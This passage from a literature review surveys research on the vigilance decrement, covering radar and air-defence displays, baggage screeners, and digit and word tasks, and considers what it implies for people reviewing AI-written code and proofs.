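Helton and Russell directly compared resting with switching tasks. In the larger of their two experiments, 521 students watched for an oval that appeared slightly too far from the centre of the screen. After about three and a half minutes, some rested for just under two minutes while a message showed how much time was left. Some continued the task, and the others switched to remembering letters, remembering the positions of dots, or watching for a particular letter. Everyone then returned to the oval task.

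The researchers measured sensitivity with A′, an alternative to d′ on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Sensitivity rose from 0.86 to 0.91 in the group that rested and fell from 0.87 to 0.83 in the group that had no break. The three groups that switched tasks came in between, and none of their changes was statistically significant. Of these three, the group that had remembered letters did best, which fits depletion because remembering letters had the least in common with watching for a misplaced oval.

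Helton and Russell had predicted this ranking and calculate that only 2 of the 120 possible rankings would have fitted their theory. The test was less strict than that makes it sound, because most accounts would predict rest at the top and uninterrupted work at the bottom. With those two places fixed, the theory predicted only that remembering letters would come first among the remaining three, which would happen by chance one time in three.

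The advantage of resting is more convincing, and it is hard to explain with a simple boredom theory, because watching a countdown is hardly more stimulating than a memory test. If the same holds for review, a reviewer who spends a break writing code will recover less than one who stops working. But the students worked for only a few minutes in total, so the experiment doesn't show how long a rest someone would need after an hour of reviewing a proof.

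### Several causes at once

More than one of these accounts may be true. Rann and Almor (2025), in *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, tried to distinguish them using a task busier than most vigilance tasks. In two experiments, 123 people spent about 12 minutes doing a tracking task in a driving simulator while responding to targets. The targets came quickly in some stretches and slowly in others.

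Rann and Almor reasoned that overload would make people's performance decline mainly in the fast stretches, and underload mainly in the slow ones. If people were weighing opportunity costs, they might get better at one task while getting worse at the other, or change how readily they responded. The decrements began at different times on different measures, especially when the targets came quickly. Rann and Almor concluded that the results supported all three explanations together.

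The experiments used two tasks, two speeds and several measures of performance, so some of the results were likely to fit each account, and they are weak support for any one of them. The experiments are more informative about the claim that demanding activity prevents a decrement. Participants steered and responded at the same time, and some aspects of their performance still declined within 12 minutes.

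Another way to combine the accounts is to suppose that both too little and too much mental load cause a decline. Hemmerich and colleagues describe a study that found a marked decrement under low and high load but none under intermediate load, but some attempts to replicate this have failed. If the pattern is real, making a dull review more demanding would help only up to a point.

### Is reviewing AI output engaging?

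Demanding work is not always engaging, which weakens the optimistic argument that reviewers' work is demanding enough to engage them and so protect them from the decrement. Grier and colleagues' inspectors rated their task as highly demanding, yet their engagement afterwards was well below normal. Reviewing AI-written code can also be demanding without being engaging. In the posts that Agarwal and colleagues studied, programmers said that reconstructing the reasons behind such code was laborious and dispiriting. A mathematician reading a surprising proof may feel differently, so engagement probably has to be measured separately for each kind of review.

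Psychologists have several ways to measure engagement. The questionnaire that Grier and colleagues used, the Dundee Stress State Questionnaire, combines questions about energy, motivation and concentration into a score for task engagement. People fill it in before and after a session, so it can't show when their engagement fell. Interrupting people during the session, as Schwartzman and colleagues did, can show this, but it might disturb someone who is following a long argument. A simple rating of interest is easier to collect. The NASA-TLX measures workload, so a high score isn't evidence that a reviewer is engaged.

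Evidence that engagement protects people is mixed. After the task, Schwartzman and colleagues asked their students to rate how interested and motivated they had been, from 1 to 9. Students who gave higher ratings had less mind wandering as the task went on, and their response times stayed steadier. Their accuracy also seemed to fall slightly less, but the difference could have been due to chance. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, cite this study among the evidence that interest and motivation reduce the decline in performance. The study supports that claim for response times but did not establish it for accuracy, which matters more in review.

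Students also gave these ratings after the task, so those who had noticed their minds wandering may have concluded that they weren't interested. They all did the same monotonous task with digits, and differences in how much people enjoy a dull task are weak evidence of what would happen if the task itself were absorbing.

Reviewers can also become engaged in something other than looking for faults. A mathematician absorbed in an elegant argument may concentrate on following it and stop checking whether each step is justified. The mathematician would report great interest and few stray thoughts, but could still miss more faults in the second hour than in the first.

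## Complex displays and real screening posts

By 1960, air forces had a practical reason to ask whether the vigilance decrement carries over to other kinds of work. A wartime radar operator looked for a single faint blip that soon vanished. On newer air-defence displays, a computer marked many aircraft at once with letters and numbers that stayed on the screen. These displays fall somewhere between the clock test and a page of code. They show much more than a clock hand, and their signals last, but the watcher still knows exactly what a signal looks like.

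### Adams's air-defence displays

Jack Adams and his group at the University of Illinois studied such displays for the US Air Force. *Experimental Studies of Human Vigilance* (Adams, 1963) summarised nine experiments in which people watched for two and a half to three hours at a time. In six earlier experiments by other researchers, people had several things to watch at once and showed no decline, so Adams was unsure whether he would find one.

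In Adams's main task, participants watched a film of aircraft symbols moving slowly across a 22-inch screen. Each symbol carried a number and the letter G. Every few minutes one G changed to an F for 20 seconds, and participants pressed buttons to report which aircraft had changed. In the first experiment they caught at least 96% of the changes in every condition, and the rate did not fall as the watch went on, so Adams measured how quickly they responded.

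In that experiment, 24 participants watched six aircraft. Half only reported the change, while the other half also had to decide whether the aircraft was above or below the middle of the screen and whether its number was odd or even. Response times rose over the three hours only in the group that just reported the change. A second experiment, with 60 people and either 6 or 36 aircraft, gave the same pattern. People responded more slowly with 36 aircraft, but their performance declined no more over time. Thackray, Bailey and Touchstone (1977), in *The Effect of Increased Monitoring Load on Vigilance Performance*, put the rise in that experiment at about one second over three hours.

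Adams concluded that the decrement was "probably of little practical consequence for most systems" of this kind. He added that military and industrial monitoring often involves decisions, so the people doing it were unlikely to show any decrement.

This result may not apply to reviewers, even though they make decisions all day. Adams's participants made their decision after noticing the signal, and noticing an F took no judgement, whereas a code reviewer needs judgement to find the fault in the first place. The statistical evidence is also uneven. In the first experiment, Adams's group showed that the two kinds of participant differed in how much they slowed, but with only 12 people of each kind. In the second, they tested each group separately and found a significant rise in one and a non-significant rise in another, which doesn't establish that the groups differ. Adams did report that another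 researcher, Monty, had confirmed the result in 1962.

Adams thought that making decisions stimulated people and so kept them alert. If so, other mental work should do the same, and he tested this with a memory task. Thirty people watched four small displays of two-digit numbers. When a new number appeared, half of them only pressed a button, while the others also had to report the number that display had shown before. Response times rose by similar amounts in both groups. Holding information in memory is a large part of reading code, but it did not keep people from slowing down in this task.

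Several of Adams's other results also bear on review:

- People were slower to notice a change when the aircraft had drifted away from the others, and this gap widened during the watch. Part of the decline therefore came from where people looked. If reviewers behave similarly, a small edit in an out-of-the-way file would suffer most late in a session.
- In one experiment, the experimenter told participants after each response how far they were from their own best average. They became faster, and stayed faster for two more sessions without this feedback. Response times still rose within every session, so feedback raised the general level without removing the decline.
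- Twelve people came back for ten sessions, nine of them on consecutive days. They slowed within sessions but did not get worse from one day to the next.
- Some participants received a signal exactly every 220 seconds, while others waited anything from 15 seconds to 15 minutes. Their response times rose to about the same extent, which counts against the idea that predictable timing protects people.

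### Longer delays on crowded screens

Three years after Adams's report, Howell, Johnston and Goldstein found a much larger effect. As Thackray and colleagues describe it, people watched a grid of computer-generated symbols for 100 minutes and pressed a button whenever one appeared or disappeared. The grid held 4, 8, 16 or 32 symbols and changed 36 or 90 times an hour. Response times rose in every condition. With 32 symbols and 36 changes an hour, the average rose from 8 seconds to 22, and the longest delays rose from 24 seconds to 46, which is long enough to matter in air traffic control.

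Thackray and colleagues, at the US Federal Aviation Administration, wanted to learn which result was more typical. They had 48 male students watch a simulated air traffic control screen for two hours. The screen showed 4, 8 or 16 aircraft, each with a small block of letters and numbers beside it. Twenty times an hour, one aircraft's altitude changed to 999, which stood for a malfunction the computer had not detected. The 999 stayed on the screen until the student responded or a minute passed.

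Students watching 4 aircraft took an average of 2.5 seconds to respond, those watching 8 took 3.7 seconds and those watching 16 took 7.6 seconds. Only the students watching 16 aircraft slowed down over the two hours. Their longest delay in each half-hour grew from an average of 17 seconds to 23, while their shortest showed no significant change. Across all three groups, the students missed one of 1,920 signals.

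Thackray and colleagues took the growth in the longest delays as a sign of lapses. That is plausible, but a general slowing would produce much the same pattern. Suppose people are equally likely to notice a signal at every moment it is visible. If their average delay rises from 6 seconds to 8, the longest of ten delays will rise from about 18 seconds to 23, but the shortest will rise by only about a fifth of a second. An experiment with 16 people could easily fail to detect such a small change.

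A follow-up gives some support to the second reading. In *A Comparison of the Vigilance Performance of Men and Women*, Thackray, Touchstone and Bailey (1978) ran the 16-aircraft task with 26 men and 26 women. This time the shortest delays also rose significantly, and the researchers suggested that their earlier sample had been too small to show this increase. Men and women slowed equally. Participants missed three of 2,080 signals.

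The students in the 1977 experiment would have been poor judges of their own decline. Those watching 16 aircraft rated themselves no more bored and no less attentive than those watching 4, and their heart rate and skin conductance changed no differently. Some closed their eyes for a couple of seconds while a signal was showing, which is too short to explain delays of 20 seconds.

Nobody has fully explained why Adams's crowded screen did so little harm. Jerison and Pickett proposed that people become inattentive when most of their glances find nothing. This fits the experiment by Howell and colleagues, where raising the signal rate removed the extra decline on crowded screens. But it also predicts a large decline for Adams's participants, who had 36 aircraft to scan and only 12 signals an hour. Howell's participants may have found their task harder because they had to remember which symbols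 had been there a moment before. But this memory demand can't explain the result with 16 aircraft, where a student could recognise 999 at a glance.

If Jerison and Pickett are right, code review is a risky case, because a reviewer may read thousands of lines for each fault.

### What a lasting signal changes

Adams's detection rates were high largely because his signals lasted 20 seconds. *The Watching* (Gawron, 2019), a review of vigilance research, lists brief, rare, weak and simple signals among the conditions that made the decrement worst for wartime radar operators. When a signal lasts longer, the same lapse in attention delays the response instead of causing a miss, so an experimenter who counts only detections won't see the lapse.

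A simple formula shows how much this matters. As before, suppose that people are equally likely to notice a signal at every moment it is visible. If they would need τ seconds on average to notice it, and it disappears after D seconds, then

share missed = e^(−D/τ)

The table applies this to the averages that Howell and colleagues measured at the beginning and end of their hardest condition.

| How long the signal lasts | Missed when the average is 8 seconds | Missed when the average is 22 seconds |
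|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 78% | 91% |
| 20 seconds | 8% | 40% |
| 60 seconds | Less than 0.1% | 7% |

If a signal never disappears, anyone who keeps looking will eventually find it, so the vigilance decrement appears only as slower detection. This seems at first to describe code review, because the code stays on the page.

But reviewers stop looking once they approve a change and open the next one. From then on the fault might as well have disappeared, so the reviewer in effect chooses D. If a fault takes five minutes of reading to notice, on average, a reviewer who spends ten minutes on the change will miss it about 14% of the time. If the average rises to ten minutes late in the day and the reviewer still spends only ten, the miss rate rises to 37%. To keep the same chance of finding the fault, the reviewer would have to spend twenty minutes, and would have to realise that this was necessary.

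The formula also assumes that the reader would eventually notice the fault. This is reasonable for an altitude of 999 but not for many conceptual faults, which Adams's results do not cover.

### Did the laboratory create the decrement?

Some psychologists doubted early on that the classic curve described real work. According to Thackray and colleagues, Elliott objected in 1960 that nobody had ever found the curve in close simulations of radar or sonar search. Performance sometimes declined slowly and steadily over a two-hour watch, but more often it did not. Kibler argued in 1965 that complex monitoring differs from simple vigilance tasks in so many ways that researchers should not generalise from one to the other without checking.

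The argument over how far vigilance research applies outside the laboratory continued for decades. Earl Wiener and Adams both took it up in *Human Factors* in 1987. In 2013, Peter Hancock argued more radically in *American Psychologist* that the decrement is an artefact of the way experimenters impose displays on people, not a basic limit of human attention.

Experimenters are unlikely to have invented the decrement, because people suspected it in the field first. Mackworth's experiments on the radar problem served to "confirm the suspicions generated in the field", according to *Workload Transition*, the book that includes *Vigilance and Target Detection*. Adams describes a similar case in American radar. When operators failed to report obvious targets, engineers found nothing wrong with the equipment, and Lindsley's team then reproduced the failures with simulated radar in 1944. Later researchers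 also reported declines in sonar monitoring and in the detection of aircraft entering a defended area.

Hancock's argument can be reconciled with this evidence, because wartime radar operators also worked with an imposed display. They did not choose what to look at, how fast it changed or when to stop. On this view, the important factor is how much control a person has over the task, which can be as little in a real job as in an experiment. A code reviewer with a short queue has a lot of control, much more than someone answering an agent's permission requests one after another.

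Laboratory participants are also mostly novices. Gawron reports that performance declined much more in newly trained operators than in experienced ones, even though the new operators seemed more motivated. One explanation is that trainees see many signals in a short time and come to expect as many on the job. Operators who had seen fewer signals in training declined less afterwards. Skilled reviewers may have more realistic expectations of how often errors occur, at least in code written by people.

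### Professional baggage screeners

Airport security provides the best evidence on trained people doing their own job. European rules allow screeners to look at X-ray images for only 20 minutes before taking a break or switching to other duties. In the doctoral thesis *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, Buser (2023) says this limit probably comes from vigilance research, because little was known about screeners themselves.

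Baggage screening resembles review more than the clock test does. The image stays visible while the screener searches it, the screener largely controls the pace, and every bag needs a decision. Threats vary in shape and often lie under other objects. But screeners, unlike most code reviewers, know what kinds of objects they are looking for.

Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) tested 71 professional screeners on an hour of simulated screening. One group took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes, and the other worked straight through. Everyone did the test twice, several weeks apart. In one session an eighth of the bags contained a gun, knife or bomb, and in the other half did. To make the comparison fair, the researchers changed to a new set of images every five minutes and scored only the first 24 in each set, which everyone had time to reach.

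Neither group got worse. Sensitivity, measured with a version of d′ that allows the signal and noise distributions to have different widths, rose slightly from the first 20 minutes to the second and then stayed about the same. Breaks made no difference to detection, but screeners who worked without them reported more distress.

The screeners' criterion did change, becoming stricter after the first 20 minutes when an eighth of the bags contained a threat and more lenient when half did. Buser attributes both changes to screeners learning how common threats were in that session. If the researchers had run only the session with fewer threats, they might have mistaken the stricter criterion for a vigilance decrement.

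The results were averages over 20-minute periods, which could hide a drop in the first few minutes. But the standard curve spreads the loss over about 35 minutes, so the second period should still have been worse than the first. Getting used to an unfamiliar test may have hidden some decline. The screeners also saw far more threats than they would at work, and nobody was in danger if they missed one.

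### Longer shifts at a working airport

*Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) followed this up with a four-month study at an international airport. The researchers asked 22 screeners to work for up to an hour at a time, but let them stop earlier if they felt tired. Another 19 kept to sessions of about 20 minutes. The airport's software inserted pictures of threats into images of real bags, much as a researcher might seed faults in code, so the researchers could measure how many the screeners found.

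The two groups found almost the same share of the inserted threats, 85.5% with longer sessions and 85.7% with shorter ones. In the group with longer sessions, detection held steady over time when screeners worked at a low or average rate, but fell when they checked many images per minute. They also became slightly faster and sent fewer bags for a manual search as a session went on.

Meuter and Lacherez reported a similar pattern in 2016 from sessions of up to 30 minutes at another airport. According to Buser and colleagues' summary, detection was stable when screeners viewed fewer than about 5.4 images a minute. Above that rate, it fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30. The total loss is similar in size to the usual vigilance decrement, but most of it came in the last ten minutes, whereas the usual decrement happens mostly early on. The late drop looks more like fatigue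 or growing haste than a typical vigilance decrement.

Buser and colleagues favour haste as the explanation. They argue that boredom should have harmed performance most when there were few images to look at, and that depleted mental resources should have made people slower. They draw instead on Rubinstein's theory that people save effort in long inspection tasks by deciding faster and saying "yes" less often. A 2007 laboratory study by Ghylin and colleagues also fits this theory. Over four hours, professional screeners found fewer threats, raised fewer false alarms and responded faster, with no measurable loss of sensitivity.

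The airport study can't confirm this explanation. The researchers knew how many bags the screeners rejected but not how many of those were harmless, so they couldn't separate a stricter criterion from a loss of sensitivity. They also measured workload by the number of images each screener got through per minute. A long line of passengers would raise that number, but so would a screener who chose to hurry. The decline at high workload may mean that pressure makes long sessions harmful, or that hurried screeners miss things.

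The freedom to stop early probably made the longer sessions look better, because the later minutes came disproportionately from people who still felt able to continue. Sessions lasted 35 minutes on average. Screeners who answered a questionnaire afterwards said the work became difficult after about 39 minutes, on average. Buser and colleagues suggested that airports could consider sessions of 30 to 40 minutes if studies at other airports gave similar results.

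Inserted threats are an imperfect test as well. Buser cites a study in which a third of the inserted images looked unrealistic, so a screener might notice the editing rather than the weapon. The thesis estimates that a screener has to see about 100 inserted threats before their score is minimally reliable. Anyone who measures code reviewers with seeded faults will face both problems, and will probably have far fewer faults per person.

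## Monitoring tasks that require judgement about meaning

Unlike airport screeners, who look for dangerous objects, code reviewers look for mistakes in what the code means. Some vigilance experiments come closer to code review by using cognitive tasks, in which the signal depends on what symbols mean. In a sensory task, by contrast, the signal differs physically from the other items, like a brighter flash or a longer line. In one cognitive task, two digits appear on a screen, and the watcher presses a key if they differ by no more than 1. The digits 6 and 7 are a signal and 6 and 9 are not, although both pairs are equally easy to see.

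Gyles and colleagues point out that comparing sensory and cognitive tasks could show where the vigilance decrement comes from. If detection falls equally in both, the cause must come after seeing or hearing. If detection hardly falls in cognitive tasks, the decrement is largely a problem of perception, and people who read clear text would have less reason to worry about it.

### Pairs of digits

Joel Warm and his group ran experiments with digit pairs in 1984. When a signal was any pair whose digits differed by at most 1, people detected fewer signals as the watch went on. Gyles and colleagues report that in several versions of the task, the detection rate fell by ten percentage points or more between the first 20 minutes and the second.

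The group also tried a harder rule, under which the two digits had to add up to between 4 and 14 as well. The digits 6 and 7 still made a signal, but 8 and 9 no longer did. This rule takes more mental arithmetic, yet detection gradually rose during the watch, which psychologists call a vigilance increment. Warm and his group thought people had become more motivated, which would fit the idea that boredom causes the usual decline.

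*Vigilance and Target Detection* treats Warm's experiments as confirming Adams's work on air-defence displays, where complex monitoring produced little or no decline. Warm's experiments are probably more relevant to review than Adams's, because Warm's participants had to do arithmetic to find out whether there was a signal. Adams's participants noticed the signal first and then made a decision about it.

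The improvement was hard to reproduce. Loeb, Noonan, Ash and Holding (1987) ran three more experiments. The first used six levels of complexity, with tones as cues, and showed a weak overall decline. The second repeated the original simple and complex tasks with cues and gave similar results. In the third, which had no tones, response times improved slightly on the most complex version. The researchers thought the tones, other differences between the tasks and possibly the participants' sex might explain some of the discrepancy. They still concluded that cognitive tasks are fairly resistant to decline. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, their work also showed that extra mental demand helps only up to a rather low level, after which the decline returns.

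Later experiments have not settled the matter, and Gyles and colleagues call the results for cognitive tasks "wildly inconsistent". Some studies found no decline or a modest one, including a 1993 study by Deaton and Parasuraman in which a signal was a pair with one even and one odd digit. At the other extreme, in a study by Claypoole, Dever, Denues and Szalma (2019), a signal was a pair whose digits differed by at most 1, and the share of signals that people detected fell by about 35 percentage points from the first six minutes to the next six. That is more than three times the typical loss in Teichner's collection of visual tasks. At most 2% of the pairs were signals, so each person's score for a six-minute block probably depended on a handful of them.

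In 1995, See, Howe, Warm and Dember combined the results of 42 vigilance studies and added the distinction between sensory and cognitive tasks to Parasuraman and Davies's taxonomy. They found that sensitivity declined across types of task, and that an increment might occur only under very select conditions. The second conclusion carries extra weight because Warm's own group had earlier reported the increment. The first is less secure because it depends on the sensitivity scores in the original studies, which are often doubtful for cognitive tasks.

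### Slips and poor visibility

Signal detection theory attributes mistakes to noisy evidence, which is reasonable when the task is to detect a faint tone. But as Gyles and colleagues argue, nobody who looks properly at 6 and 9 thinks they differ by 1. People who get such a pair wrong have usually looked away, pressed the wrong key or run out of time. If these slips become more common, d′ falls, even though people can still tell the pairs apart as well as before.

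Gyles and colleagues also suspect that some supposedly cognitive tasks tested eyesight. In a 1995 experiment by Mouloua and Parasuraman, people watched a stream of capital letters for an occasional lower-case one. Performance declined more when other letters surrounded the lower-case letter or when it appeared away from the centre of the screen, both of which make letters harder to see. In a 1993 experiment by Matthews, Davies and Holley, people had to spot particular digits partly hidden behind speckled visual noise.

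The same doubt applies to an experiment with words. Epling, Edgar and colleagues (2019), in *Is Semantic Vigilance Impaired by Narrative Memory Demands?*, asked 35 students to press a key whenever a word named a living thing, such as "dog". The words appeared 48 times a minute, for a quarter of a second each, in semi-transparent letters over a grid of circles. When this was their only task, the students responded to 66% of the words for living things. They presumably knew which words named living things, so many of their misses must have come from failing to read the word in time.

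Detection did not decline over the five minutes, although it had declined on the same task in an earlier study by some of the same researchers. They suggest that students may have learned as they went along, which would have hidden a decline. Five minutes is also a short time to look for one.

In another condition, the students also had to follow a recorded story about a building fire and remember it for a test afterwards. Epling and colleagues reasoned that if monotony makes people miss signals, an interesting story might help, but detection was slightly lower, at 62%. This is little evidence about whether interesting work keeps people from missing signals, because the story competed with the words for attention. Engaging code, by contrast, would hold the reviewer's attention on the material that contains the faults.

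### Words and lures

Thomson, Besner and Smilek, who had proposed the resource-control account, used a word task to question the evidence for losses of sensitivity. In their 2016 online experiment, people responded to the names of four-legged animals, such as "cougar" and "squirrel". About 46 words appeared each minute, and one in ten named a four-legged animal. Psychologists call this kind of task semantic vigilance. In *Brain Connectivity Analysis Under Semantic Vigilance and Enhanced Mental States*, Al-Shargie, Tariq and colleagues (2019) note that such tasks don't fit neatly into either the sensory or the cognitive class, because people have to perceive the word as well as understand it.

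In the standard version, the other words were ones such as "apple" and "phone". In a second version, one word in ten was a lure, meaning an animal without four legs, such as "canary" or "lobster". Almost nobody mistakes a phone for a four-legged animal, so without lures the false alarm rate stays near zero, which makes the usual measures unreliable.

This is easy to see with A′, the alternative to d′ that Helton and Russell used. With H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate,

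A′ = 1/2 + (H − F)(1 + H − F) / (4H(1 − F))

When F is zero, this reduces to

A′ = 3/4 + H/4

The supposed measure of sensitivity is then just the hit rate on a different scale, so any fall in hits will look like a loss of sensitivity, whatever caused it.

Suppose a watcher becomes stricter but is no worse at telling four-legged animals from other animals. Hits fall from 90% to 80%, and false alarms on lures fall from 30% to 17%. A′ stays at about 0.88 when calculated against the lures, but falls from 0.975 to 0.95 when calculated against ordinary words, which never produce a false alarm. Someone who saw only the second score would conclude that the watcher had lost sensitivity.

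In *Can Vigilance Tasks Be Administered Online?*, Claypoole, Neigel and colleagues repeated the experiment in a laboratory with 130 students, roughly half in each version. The same five researchers had already criticised Thomson's approach in print. They argued that a single sensitivity score is hard to interpret when a task includes lures, because people must tell signals from lures, signals from ordinary words, and lures from ordinary words.

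As in the online experiment, hits and false alarms both fell over about 11 minutes, and responses slowed. In the version with lures, hits dropped sharply and then partly recovered, whereas online they had fallen steadily.

Whether people appeared to lose sensitivity in this task depended on the experiment and the index. A′ declined over time online, but A′ and d′ both rose in the laboratory. When the researchers counted only false alarms on lures, A′ did not change significantly online and rose significantly in the laboratory. Claypoole and colleagues advise researchers to choose the index with care, but that would not have resolved the disagreement between the two experiments on ordinary A′.

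Neither more frequent lapses nor a stricter criterion explains why d′ rose in the laboratory, since lapses would lower it and a stricter criterion should leave it unchanged. The students probably became better at sorting the words with practice, even as they missed more of the four-legged animals. Part of the fall in hits may therefore come from a fault that reviewers share, if they stop reporting things they are unsure about.

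The fall in hits matters more for reviewing AI output than the dispute over sensitivity does. The participants knew what the words meant and which animals have four legs, but they still missed more signals by the end of the task, so judging meaning did not by itself prevent a decline.

### The average of four numbers

Gyles and colleagues designed a task that avoids both faulty measurement and poor visibility. Participants imagined they were watching a computer network for malicious activity. Every 1.5 seconds, four three-digit numbers appeared in a column, each representing the activity on one server. The numbers averaged 490 for normal activity and 510 for malicious activity, with a standard deviation of 20 in both cases. Participants pressed the space bar if they thought the four numbers together showed malicious activity. One column in five represented malicious activity.

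The numbers were large and clear, so eyesight did not limit performance. But they varied so much that a normal column could easily average more than 500, so participants had to estimate the average and make the kind of uncertain judgement that signal detection theory requires. The highest possible d′ was 1.0 for a person who looked at only one of the four numbers and 2.0 for a person who averaged all four perfectly.

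The researchers recruited 200 people online and analysed 180 of them. After a short practice with feedback, participants did the task for 12 minutes without any. The researchers compared the first four minutes with the last four, using a model of the same form as a psychometric curve:

P(yes) = (1 − λ) · Φ((R − k)/σ) + λ · g

Here R is the true average of the four numbers on the screen and σ is the noise in the participant's estimate of it.

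Participants' answers barely changed. The hit rate fell by 1.0 percentage point and the false-alarm rate by 0.8, and the data were consistent with no change in either. Response times stayed at about 0.82 seconds. A researcher with only these figures would have reported no vigilance decrement, but the model's estimates suggested that several underlying factors had changed.

| | First four minutes | Last four minutes | What the data favour |
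|---|---|---|---|
| Lapse rate (λ) | 5% | 7% | A change, by 28 to 1 |
| Chance of "yes" during a lapse (g) | 70% | 56% | A change, by 3 to 1 |
| Noise in the estimated average (σ) | 8.7 | 8.0 | A change, by 6 to 1 |
| Cutoff (k) | 498.6 | 498.6 | No change, by 9 to 1 |

People lapsed more often and were less likely to answer "yes" when they lapsed. These changes alone would have lowered the hit rate by about 1.4 points. But people also estimated the averages more accurately, which alone would have raised it by about 1 point, so the effects largely cancelled out.

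The gain in accuracy was small. The average of four numbers varies with a standard deviation of 10, so an attentive participant's sensitivity is

d′ = 20 / √(100 + σ²)

This gives about 1.51 at the start and 1.56 at the end. Depletion theory predicts a fall. Parasuraman and Davies's taxonomy more tentatively predicts one too, because participants compared each column with a remembered standard 40 times a minute. Participants rated their mental effort at 80 out of 100, so the task was demanding enough to test depletion theory.

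The gain is the least certain of the changes. When the researchers compared the first six minutes with the last six, the data no longer favoured a change in noise, while the evidence for more lapses remained strong. People may have got better with practice, or used two or three of the numbers at first and all four later. Gyles and colleagues also consider growing motivation, Warm's explanation for his increment, but more motivated people should not have lapsed more often.

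The 70% chance of answering "yes" during a lapse is also odd. Participants answered "no" by doing nothing, so people whose minds had wandered should seldom have answered "yes". The model's lapses probably include more than daydreaming, such as pressing the bar out of habit, or pressing it so late that the computer counted it as a response to the next column. The researchers found much the same changes when they assumed that people never answered "yes" during a lapse, so the rise in lapses doesn't depend on the 70% figure.

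The researchers excluded 20 people for scoring a d′ below 0.25, which could have hidden some decline. If a single bad block was enough for exclusion, the rule would have removed anyone who started well and then gave up. But even if all 20 had lost 30 points, the average loss across the full 200 would have been only about 4 points.

### A stable criterion

In sensory tasks, people usually become stricter over time about what they count as a target. *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement* (Skinner, Cook and colleagues, 2026) reports this for a continuous performance task, a laboratory test in which items appear one at a time. Gyles and colleagues' participants, however, kept the same cutoff throughout.

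The researchers think the instructions explain this. They had told participants that normal activity usually gives values below 500 and malicious activity values above it. Participants could remember "500" as a word, whereas someone listening for a slightly louder tone has to remember a sound and learn from experience how loud the tone must be to count.

The position of the cutoff supports this explanation. The share of malicious columns fell from half in the practice session to a fifth in the main task, and the instructions warned participants that signals would be less common. According to the model, people with that much noise should have moved their cutoff up to about 512 to minimize errors. Participants left it just below 500 and raised false alarms on about 30% of the normal columns.

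If a stated standard keeps people from becoming stricter, a team could easily help its reviewers by writing down what they must always report, such as any database query that includes unchecked user input. The reviewers would then not have to rely on their sense of what is worth mentioning. However, a clear rule may not be enough. People in the word experiments had a rule they could keep in their heads, "four-legged animal", and still appeared to become stricter on the standard measures. Lapses can look like a stricter criterion on those measures, though, so the two findings may not conflict. A written rule also covers only the faults that someone thought of in advance.

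### Rarity and the size of the decline

Gyles and colleagues found almost no change over 12 minutes, whereas Claypoole and her co-workers had found a loss of 35 points in the same length of time. The most obvious difference between the experiments is how common the signals were.

| Experiment | What counts as a signal | Share of signals | Change in detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claypoole, Dever, Denues and Szalma | Digits that differ by at most 1 | 2% or less | Fell by about 35 points in 12 minutes |
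| Warm's group, simple rule | Digits that differ by at most 1 | 10% or less | Fell, often by 10 points or more |
| Warm's group, harder rule | The same, with a sum between 4 and 14 | 10% or less | Rose gradually |
| Thomson, Besner and Smilek; Claypoole and colleagues | Four-legged animals | 10% | Fell both times in about 11 minutes |
| Epling and colleagues | Living things | 20% | No clear change in 5 minutes |
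| Gyles and colleagues | Numbers that average above 500 | 20% | No clear change in 12 minutes |

Apart from the disputed increment, detection fell in the experiments with rarer signals and held steady in those with more common ones. The six experiments differ in many other ways, so they can't establish that rarity is the cause. The experiments with 20% signals were also short, and their participants may still have been improving with practice. But the pattern is a reason not to treat the flat result as typical. If serious faults in AI-written code are rare, reviewing it is more like the experiments at the top of the table, where signals were rarer, than those at the bottom.

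### How close these tasks come to expert review

None of these tasks requires what reviewers would call understanding. Checking whether two digits differ by 1 takes about a second, and nothing learned from one pair helps with the next. Someone checking a ten-page proof, by contrast, has to keep the argument in mind throughout, and a step on page eight may be wrong only because of a condition on page two.

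Participants also know the rule before they start, whereas a reviewer may miss a security hole that no rule they know would reveal. That reviewer would have missed the hole in the first minute too, so the miss is not evidence of a vigilance decrement. To detect a decrement, a study of review would need faults that the same people can find when they are fresh.

Participants work at a forced pace, so they can't go back or slow down as reviewers can. The experiments may therefore overstate how many faults a careful reviewer would miss, and they don't show how much longer the reviewer would need.

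Answering an agent's permission requests is the closest match among the ways people oversee AI, although the user has no rule as clear as "more than 500".

The participants were mostly students or people recruited online, with a few minutes of practice. Learning can explain some of their steady or improving performance. Experts seem to have less left to learn, but they also learn during a review. Somebody who has read thirty files of an unfamiliar program knows how it usually handles errors, and so more easily notices a file that handles them differently. Over the same period, their attention may lapse more often. As in Gyles and colleagues' experiment, the share of faults they find could stay level while both changes happen.

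A decline in review would probably be easiest to see among reviewers who already know a program well, because they have little left to learn about it that would offset their lapses. If lapses increase in review as they did in the number task, detection should fall more during a long session on familiar code than on new code, even though familiar code is easier to understand.

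## Performance over hours of demanding mental work

Students taking a long exam and nurses giving medical advice by telephone have to think about almost every item, rather than wait for rare signals. That makes them similar to a mathematician checking a proof, who can't settle into giving the same answer to every step. The students and nurses also work for hours, whereas many of the experiments with digits and words lasted about ten minutes.

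### Longer tests and tiredness

In *Test length and cognitive fatigue*, Ackerman and Kanfer (2009) tested whether mental fatigue lowers average scores on longer tests. The 239 participants, all first-year university students, each took three versions of the SAT, an American college admission test, in sessions of three and a half, four and a half, and five and a half hours. The order of the sessions varied between students so that practice could not favour any one length.

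Students felt more tired the longer they worked. Their average scores, however, were higher in the longer sessions than in the shortest one.

A session average could hide a decline near the end. The students may have warmed up over the first few hours, or tried harder because they felt tired. But any late decline was too small to lower the averages for the longer sessions to that of the shortest.

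The students' personality, interests and motivation predicted how tired they felt better than the length of the test did. Tiredness is therefore a doubtful guide to how well someone is working, and other studies support this. Baggage screeners who went without breaks were more distressed but detected threats just as well. Students watching 16 aircraft slowed down but rated themselves no less attentive than those watching 4. If a team tells its reviewers to stop when they feel tired, some may stop while they are still working well, and others may continue even though they are working poorly.

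### The same question, early or late

Average scores can't show when performance changes during a test. To find out, researchers need to place the same question early for some people and late for others.

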